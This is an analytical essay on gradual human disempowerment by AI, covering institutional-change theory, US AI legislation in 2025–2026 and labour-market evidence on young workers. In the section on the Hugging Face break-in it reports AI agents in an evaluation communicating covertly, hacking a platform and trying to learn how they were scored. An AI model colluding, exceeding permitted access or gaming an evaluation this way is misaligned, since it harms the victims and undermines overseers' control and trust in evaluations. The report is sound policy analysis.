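In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They say Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers are so unpredictable that governments may need to stop companies from selling some products.

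Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose such restrictions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it is precautionary, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so it controlled exports, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

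The encryption case is the kind of false alarm missing from Casper and colleagues' history. But it is weaker evidence against measures to address gradual disempowerment. A law requiring planning officers to decide before seeing the software's answer would be precautionary, but it would apply to the councils that make the decisions, and parliament would pass it in the normal way.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because criminals can misuse AI before organisations adopt it. Slow adoption protects people more directly from gradual disempowerment, which depends on organisations adopting AI.

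They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and more openness from companies. The power problem therefore applies to resilience too. A government that plans to rely on resilience needs to start building it well before the harm appears, so the most prominent argument for restraint depends on a good deal of early action.

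### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios underestimate the people who would oppose them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process.

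Jedlička's missing mechanism begins with how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may organise against it whether or not AI was the cause. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

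He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment therefore seems unlikely to him. He suggests instead that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social change, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. People who heard a prediction of disempowerment could then act to prevent it, making the prediction false.

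The votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička's view that people will not stay passive. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers in his historical cases often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Some of his mechanisms even work in AI's favour, since people who earn their living from AI companies, or who have become attached to an AI companion, may defend the technology against its critics.

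Jedlička's critique gives reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that resistance would stop a decline in time, because he does not specify when resistance would win. That depends on competition and on whether opposition grows faster than strikes, votes and protest lose their force. Mowshowitz expects companies and countries that keep people in charge to lose to those that do not, which would shrink the differences between countries. If those differences persist, as Jedlička expects, countries that adopt AI slowly could preserve human skills and show faster adopters what they had lost.

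### Leaving the problem to later AI

Some problems may be easier to solve with more capable AI. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore proposed sorting problems by deadline. People can leave some until AI can help, but have to deal with others before the opportunity passes.

Gradual disempowerment seems at first like a problem that can wait until people have worked out how to make AI trustworthy. Mowshowitz points out that relying on AI for that work is risky, because the work requires a trustworthy AI to begin with. But gradual disempowerment would still threaten people after the work was done, and they could then ask a trusted AI more intelligent than themselves how to remain in charge.

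Mowshowitz thinks this could work but would not want it to be the main plan, because people might already have taken irreversible steps. His example is making extremely capable AI available to everyone, which could greatly reduce the remaining options. He also thinks people could pass the point of no return well before they suffered the worst consequences.

Some decisions can wait longer than others. A government can leave the exact rate of a tax on AI until later, since it can change the rate in any budget. But it needs to decide sooner whether to keep its police and planning officers, because they might be gone by the time AI can give good advice about this.

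Even good advice from AI would help more with the information problem than with the power problem. AI might work out which rule would best protect people's influence, but people would still need the power to put it into effect. They would also need to judge whether the advice was sound. Nobody has a program that can check advice on how to govern the way a program can check every step of an AI's mathematical proof. A parliament with no experts of its own would have to trust AI's advice on how to depend less on AI.

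Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with competitors no person could match. A delegate might help a tenant negotiate with a landlord who also used AI. Whether the tenant gained influence would depend on her being able to tell when the delegate was representing her badly, and to replace it. People can test this while they still know how to negotiate for themselves, by comparing what the delegate agrees to with what they would have accepted.

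## When do institutions become open to change?

A government that wants to act against gradual disempowerment still has to get a measure passed, and most institutions resist change most of the time. Some political scientists think institutions change mainly in short bursts, while others think small changes add up until little of the original institution is left. Both could be right about gradual disempowerment, because people may lose influence slowly but have only brief opportunities to protect it.

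### Critical junctures

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. During this period, the constraints on powerful people loosen, which gives them more options. Their choices then start a process that narrows the options again.

Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. The "probability jump" is how much more likely the outcome became during the juncture, and it counts for more if the outcome ended up nearly certain. "Temporal leverage" is how long the juncture's legacy lasted divided by how long the juncture itself lasted.

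Their example is Germany in January 1933, as the historian Henry Turner described it. Germany could no longer return to full democracy that month, but it could still have become a military dictatorship instead of a Nazi one. About a dozen men decided the outcome, and on 30 January Hitler became chancellor. The juncture lasted one month and the regime lasted 12 years, or 144 months, so the temporal leverage was 144. If the same men had taken six years to decide, the leverage would have been 2.

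Capoccia and Kelemen combine the two measures in a formula:

Criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(L ÷ D)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. D is the length of the juncture and L is the length of its legacy. The logarithm (ln) prevents an event from scoring highly just because it happened long ago. For Germany, it turns 144 into about 5, and a regime that lasted twice as long would have added only 0.7.

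Under the formula, a decision taken years before an outcome can matter more than one taken on the last day. A decision that raises the outcome's probability from 10 to 60 per cent scores 0.33 on the first part of the formula, while one that raises it from 90 to 95 per cent scores 0.05. Nobody can measure such probabilities for real events. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to help historians make their arguments more explicit, and don't expect them to calculate scores.

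A critical juncture can also end without change. Capoccia studied European democracies that nearly collapsed between the world wars but survived. A historian who looked only at the democracies that fell would have trouble telling which decisions made the difference. A juncture for one institution may leave others untouched, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI has brought "society" to a critical juncture without saying which institution.

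*The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (Soifer, 2010) separates two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on change, and productive conditions determine what happens while those constraints are loose. In Hitler's rise to power, Germany's political and social crisis was the permissive condition, and politicians' deals with Hitler were the productive one. Public alarm about AI could likewise make a legislature willing to act without determining what it passes.

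### Change without a juncture

Many institutions have changed completely without going through a critical juncture. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four ways this happens, building on earlier work by Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Type of change | What happens to the rules | Mahoney and Thelen's example | What it could look like with AI |
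|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets gradually take over from state control in China and Cuba | A council abolishes its planning officers' posts and lets software decide |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | European conservatives add voluntary pensions alongside public ones | The council offers a faster route to applicants who accept a decision by software |
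| Drift | The rules stay the same, but changed circumstances alter their effect | Japan's ruling party leaves electoral districts alone while voters move to the cities | An officer must still approve every decision, but now has 300 drafts a day to read |
| Conversion | People use the same rules for a new purpose | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation | The council treats software as an "officer" under the existing law |

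Drift is especially hard to prevent. Groups strong enough to block a new law can keep an old one in force, but to stop drift they have to get something new passed. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of monarchies, which kept their formal institutions while parliaments took over the business of government. Planning officers might similarly have enough allies to save their posts but not enough to win a limit on how many drafts each officer handles.

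Drift can also be deliberate. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party had strong support in the countryside, and by leaving electoral districts unchanged it made rural votes count for more than urban ones. A government that benefited from its citizens' loss of influence could leave the voting laws as they were while AI reduced its need for voters, without having to take away their votes.

People can also use the gap between a rule and its enforcement to strengthen the rule. In 1964 the US Congress created a commission against discrimination at work and deliberately made it weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world. A weak law on human oversight of AI could become stronger in the same way, if some officials and judges still had the will and competence to enforce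 it.

Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is drift, with some layering. Constitutions, elections and courts remain, but their effect changes because the state and the economy no longer need people's work. Capoccia and Kelemen would probably not call this a critical juncture. They argue that when a cause accumulates slowly, it may eventually pass a tipping point, but the outcome becomes steadily more likely and no short period stands out as the time when choices mattered most.

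Gradual disempowerment would not be a juncture, because there would be no period in which a few people could decide the outcome. People would lose their influence through choices by thousands of firms and offices, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, where councils bought planning software one at a time. The length of the process alone would not rule out a juncture. If people lost their influence over 20 years and did not regain it for 200, the temporal leverage would still be 200/20, or 10.

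Yet Capoccia and Kelemen also give a reason to doubt that model. Arthur had illustrated it with drivers on an island who gradually settle on one side of the road, but in much of Europe governments made that choice. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice to other countries. A national law could similarly settle which kind of planning software councils may buy, even after hundreds had begun to choose for themselves. Drift is therefore a better description of how people would lose influence than of how they could protect it.

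### How policy windows open and close

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. Drawing largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he compared policymaking to three streams that mostly flow separately.

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate solutions, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, changes in the public mood and campaigns by interest groups. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that even a newly appointed judge can set this stream moving.

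A policy window opens when the three streams come together. Usually someone has to join them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. A member of parliament who has spent years promoting a rule on human oversight might wait for a scandal and a sympathetic minister, then present the rule as the answer to the scandal. Some windows open on a schedule, with budgets and elections, so reformers can plan for them.

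Windows for change can close because lawmakers have passed a measure, even a weak one, and feel they have dealt with the problem. They can also close because lawmakers have tried and failed, the news has moved on, or the officials who cared have left. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) emphasise that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to work out a solution from scratch. Most windows close before anybody uses them, which is the main argument for preparing measures in advance.

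Kingdon's framework describes past decisions better than it predicts new ones. After a law passes, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that coincided. The framework also mainly explains how subjects get onto the agenda, and many of those subjects produce no law.

### Can a slow loss produce a focusing event?

Focusing events often open policy windows. Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, defined them in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) as sudden and fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

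The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989 is a typical case. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also found that an event's effect depends on who is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers who wanted stricter earthquake preparations could press their case after each earthquake. Fewer people pushed for hurricane preparations in this way, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

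Gradual disempowerment fits this definition badly. It does not happen on a particular date or in a particular place, and many of the people affected might not know that anything had happened to them. It could still produce scandals when software makes a serious mistake and the victims cannot find anyone who can overrule the software.

The British Post Office scandal shows how long such victims can wait. From 1999 the Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, which reported shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, often based on Horizon's figures. Journalists reported the problem in 2009, and in 2019 the High Court found that the software had serious faults. Parliament did not pass a law to quash the convictions until May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. The law left in place the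 legal presumption that computers work properly, which had made it hard for the victims to defend themselves.

People who can't count on a focusing event for their own issue may have to use one that concerns something else. Kingdon describes how supporters of urban public transport in the United States promoted much the same solution for different problems. They first presented it as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to clean the air when the public became more worried about air pollution, and then as a way to save fuel during the energy crisis of the 1970s.

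Supporters could likewise give different reasons for a rule that planning officers must decide before they see the software's answer. After a cyberattack, they could say that it limits what a hacker could do by corrupting the software. After mass redundancies, they could say that it preserves skilled jobs. But the problem used to justify a measure also shapes it. Legislators who passed the rule as a defence against hackers might apply it to power stations and hospitals but not to planning offices, where nobody expected an attack.

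### The fight over state AI laws

Several events in American politics in 2025 and 2026 test these ideas. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate's version pressured states by threatening to withhold federal money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

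The vote was partly about human influence, though few of the senators would have described it that way. The House version of the moratorium covered laws on automated decision systems as well as AI models. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, let people who were harmed by an automated decision about a job or a loan appeal it, with review by a person where technically feasible. A ten-year moratorium would have blocked such rules while AI was spreading fastest and stopped states from trying out others.

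The vote settled little, although it looked decisive. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were again seeking support for overriding state laws. They failed to get an override into the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By Capoccia and Kelemen's measures, the vote was a weak candidate for a critical juncture because it made a federal override less likely for only a few months.

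The next attempt to preempt state laws offered federal rules for developers in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

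For gradual disempowerment, the wording of the override matters more than how long it lasts. A state law requiring human review of automated decisions would regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it, so it might survive the Obernolte-Trahan draft. It would have been much less likely to survive the House moratorium of 2025.

### A break-in and the proposals that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

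The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could follow. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", but it was a warning about companies losing control of their agents, which is a different problem from citizens losing influence over their government. Laws that respond to it will probably deal mainly with security. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

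On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research on its own successors. They did not ask for protection of voters' or workers' influence, but their proposal would still be useful against gradual disempowerment, because having the option to slow AI development would give society more time to notice what it is losing.

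*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI by September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The break-in was one of several causes for alarm that summer, so its separate effect is hard to judge.

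The Senate's leading negotiators were working on a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes its terms, which Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz, one of the three senators running the talks, said he was concerned about biological and nuclear threats.

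None of those terms addresses a slow loss of influence, and one could make it worse. A power to block models would give the government more control over AI without making the government more dependent on its citizens. A broad override could also remove state laws that give people a right to human review.

This window closed, or at least narrowed, much as one would expect from Kingdon's account. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on the electricity costs of AI. A day later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the elections.

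Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown that month. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess its risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

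Amodei's measures also concern catastrophe and the pace of development, and they apply to the companies that build AI. The waiting period could still help with gradual disempowerment. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, and the rule delayed each one by a full 90 days. Six generations would then take about four and a half years instead of three. Legislators would gain a year and a half, but councils and employers could keep replacing people with the models they already had.

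### The opening after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the biggest change that year in what Kingdon calls the politics stream. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in exit polls that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The AI industry's election spending had mostly failed in contested races, so lawmakers also had less reason to fear it.

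AI then became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both of them asking for a "day-one plan" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He warned that AI was taking away the first rung of the career ladder for young people and could lead to "even more massive concentrations of wealth", and he described the possible consequences as irreversible.

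Those worries are close to gradual disempowerment, but most of Hickenlooper's remedies address other problems. He asked for outside evaluation of AI, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. Apart from a call to promote competition, none of his proposals dealt with jobs or concentrated wealth. In Kingdon's terms, lost influence had begun to enter the problem stream, but the policy stream contained few ways to address it.

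Van Hollen replied with his own plan. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports his argument that the American people, not a few technology leaders, should decide how AI is developed and governed. This argument is about influence, though it concerns companies' influence over citizens more than AI replacing citizens. Van Hollen's proposals include compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for harm caused by their products, and a joint congressional committee. He also wants a full Senate debate on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill that would limit how the largest online platforms favour their own products.

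The new majority has not agreed on a bill. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that on 20 November Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits quickly. They also have other issues to attend to. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia. By 4 December, the party was also looking further ahead, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

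The election creates only a limited opening for new laws. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto bills. A bill would therefore need Republican support, which is easier to find for measures against biological weapons than for measures that protect workers' bargaining power.

An earlier opportunity came when the release of ChatGPT made AI a national issue. In 2023, Schumer led the Senate's work on AI and sought support from both parties, but Hickok and Rotenberg argue that he wasted the opportunity by doing much of this work in closed meetings. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Public hearings alone might not have produced one, but they would at least have let people outside the industry put other problems on the agenda.

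Some remedies for lost influence would need only small additions to what Democrats already propose. A law requiring independent evaluation could make evaluators test whether the people who supervise an AI system catch its mistakes. Democrats gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027, and congressional committees can use it without the president's approval. Hendrix and Jackson list planned investigations of surveillance and of the immigration authorities, which a committee could use to find out how much those agencies have delegated to AI.

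### Recognising a juncture while it is happening

Nobody can yet say whether 2026 or 2027 will prove a critical juncture, because the definition depends on how long the consequences last. Historians usually find junctures by starting from a known outcome and working backwards. This makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was and hides the occasions when people could have changed something and didn't. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask historians to reconstruct what the people involved could have chosen at the time, including the options they rejected. Turner could do this for January 1933 only decades later, using previously unavailable documents.

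People at the time can also misidentify the juncture. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gave rights directly to individuals and took precedence over national law. Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that these famous rulings were a critical juncture. National courts and governments took until 1979 to accept them everywhere, and the court could have made the same rulings later.

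They find a better candidate in Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. It let national judges refer questions of European law to the European court. The judges used it so often that the court built up a large body of law, which helped turn a treaty between states into something close to a constitution. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee what it would do.

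Policy windows are easier to recognise than critical junctures, because people can see when the public is worried and legislators are drafting bills. It is much harder to tell which part of a bill will matter most in 30 years. American negotiators have argued mostly about who should test the most advanced models. The definition of the state laws that Congress would override has attracted less attention, but it could determine whether any state may still require a person, rather than an AI, to make a decision.

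## Which indicators could show a loss of influence, and what do they show now?

Reformers who get a chance to pass a law will need evidence that people are losing influence. Most figures so far show how widely people use AI or how it may be affecting jobs. These are easier to count than influence, but people can stay in charge even if they use AI for nearly everything, and keeping their jobs doesn't guarantee that they keep control.

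### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state.

| System | Metric | What it would capture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | How much of a country's income people earn by working |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | How much of the economy's output comes from AI |
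| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who decides what firms produce, buy and invest in |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | How much money moves without a person choosing where |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with industries that rely on people | Where economic power is collecting |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made by AI | Who creates the stories and ideas people live with |
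| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | How far AI has taken the place of friends and advisers |
| Culture | How ideas spread as AI becomes more common | Whether people still get their ideas mainly from one another |
| Culture | AI's ability to persuade, move people emotionally and invent ideologies | How strongly AI could shape culture, even if it does not yet |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Whether people can still understand the law |
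| State | AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces | How much the state still needs officials, police and soldiers |
| State | How well democratic methods such as elections change outcomes | Whether citizens can still direct the state |

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes tracking how a loss of human influence in one system affects the others. For example, lobbying turns money into political power, so one measure would be the share of lobbying done by AI.

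Some of these metrics could mislead. Suppose AI takes over 1,000 reports that people used to write for $100 each, and writes them for $1 each. GDP used to include $100,000 for this work and now includes $1,000. AI does all of the writing, but its measured share of the economy is tiny. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI might even help people understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point. Nobody has observed a society that AI has disempowered, so we don't know which indicator values would be worrying.

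Labour's share of income is the metric with the longest record. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. A different official measure, for American businesses outside farming, was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But generative AI can't have caused most of the decline since 2000, because it happened before 2015. A falling share could also have other causes, such as weaker trade unions or more powerful companies.

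### Use, dependence and influence

Use is how much work people give to AI, dependence is how badly they would manage without it, and influence is whether they can still get a different result when they want one. Disempowerment means a loss of influence, but most of the table's metrics measure use. Labour's share of GDP measures something closer to the economy's dependence on people, which is the source of their implicit influence.

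People can use AI more without losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Two hypothetical councils each receive 1,000 planning applications a year. The first lets AI software decide 900 of them. Its officers decide the other 100 and check a random sample of the software's decisions. After an election, the new councillors want more flats, so they change the software's instructions, and the approval rate for flats rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The voters get what they asked for, even though AI makes 90 per cent of the decisions. If the software failed, the officers would have enough practice to train others and take the work back.

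In the second council, software drafts every decision, and an officer signs the drafts with little time to read them. Officially, the software decides nothing. New councillors want more flats here too, but nobody on the staff knows why the software drafts refusals, and the supplier won't change a product it sells to 200 councils. The approval rate stays at 40 per cent. People have the same legal authority as before, but they can no longer change the result.

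A government that counted automated decisions would worry about the first council and overlook the second. Counting how often officers overrule the software could also mislead, because the count depends on both how many mistakes the software makes and how many the officers catch. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a mistake and the officers catch 80 per cent of those mistakes. They overrule 16 drafts and miss four mistakes. If 160 drafts contain a mistake and the officers catch only 10 per cent, they also overrule 16 but miss 144. An inspector could tell the two cases apart by adding known mistakes to the drafts and counting how many the officers catch.

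Even this test covers only single decisions. It would not show whether voters can change the council's policy, which becomes clear only when they try. Influence is hard to observe because, while the software happens to approve what most residents want, a council that controls it can produce the same decisions as one that does not.

### What three countries' data say about young workers

There is better data on work than on culture or the state, and economists have paid particular attention to people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

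Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left a shortfall of 19 per cent in the exposed jobs compared with the level if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell, so the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer of them.

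Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to do this with data on the tasks people give Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task itself, but did not fall in the same way where Claude mostly helped a person do it.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in French hiring. Their October 2026 post for the Banque de France, *Generative AI*, reports that firms have cut permanent hiring of young people most in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures, from more than 1,500 occupations, and adds that the gap between occupations is smaller for older workers. Fewer contracts are ending too,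 and firms that say they use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total number of employees.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency's study used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Young people's hiring rate fell in jobs exposed to AI, but it fell more in jobs with little exposure.

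| Country | What the study measured | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian group includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants while they study. Surveys also include few people of the same age in the same occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the main American household survey too noisy for such narrow groups, so the Canadian survey might miss a fall that affected only some recent graduates. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* likewise finds little sign of a large effect, but it reports some hints that certain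 people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

The American result may also be too large. ADP's customers are bigger than the average firm, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their figures against a larger national survey for 2022 to 2024. The survey showed a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data over the same period.

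In the euro area, manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, according to Banque de France (2026). This does not prove that AI creates jobs, since firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI.

### Several explanations for one fall in hiring

If the American gap is real, AI is one possible cause. Others are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, excessive hiring during the pandemic, and the partial move of office work into people's homes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adjusting for them statistically. They used firms that had been in the data since 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

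| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 |
| How much of the work people do from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All of these | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half of it. One possible explanation is that school and university closures during the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, which would have hurt the occupations that hire them even without AI. Another is that AI may be particularly good at what a degree teaches, because so much of it is written down. Education would then be part of how AI affects young workers, and adjusting for it would hide some of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot show which explanation is right.

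The pandemic also explains part of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by the middle of 2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if firms had just been correcting their pandemic hiring, the fall would have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its old level, but it continued for more than three years. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5 per cent in 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, told The Canadian Press that people often mistake this kind of correction for an effect of AI. Mehdi also mentioned American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration.

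Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that it weakens employers' incentive to hire young people, plausibly because beginners learn much of their job from the colleagues around them. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and employment became much weaker once they took remote work into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, the link remained. They think the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

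Employers' accounts of their own decisions are not reliable. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Firms can also cut hiring because they expect AI to take over work it isn't doing yet.

The cause matters for policy. If firms stopped hiring because credit was expensive, they would start again when it became cheaper, and a law to limit automation would address the wrong problem. If AI is the cause, hiring could keep falling as AI improves. The evidence makes it likely that AI has contributed to the American decline, but it does not show how much.

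Even a complete answer would show only that employers are less dependent on beginners, whereas employees' influence rests on what happens when they refuse to do something. Experienced workers have kept their jobs and most of their pay, and a shortage of new colleagues might strengthen their position for a time. The danger to employees' influence comes later, if hiring fewer beginners now leaves too few people who can do the work without AI.

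### What data could separate the explanations

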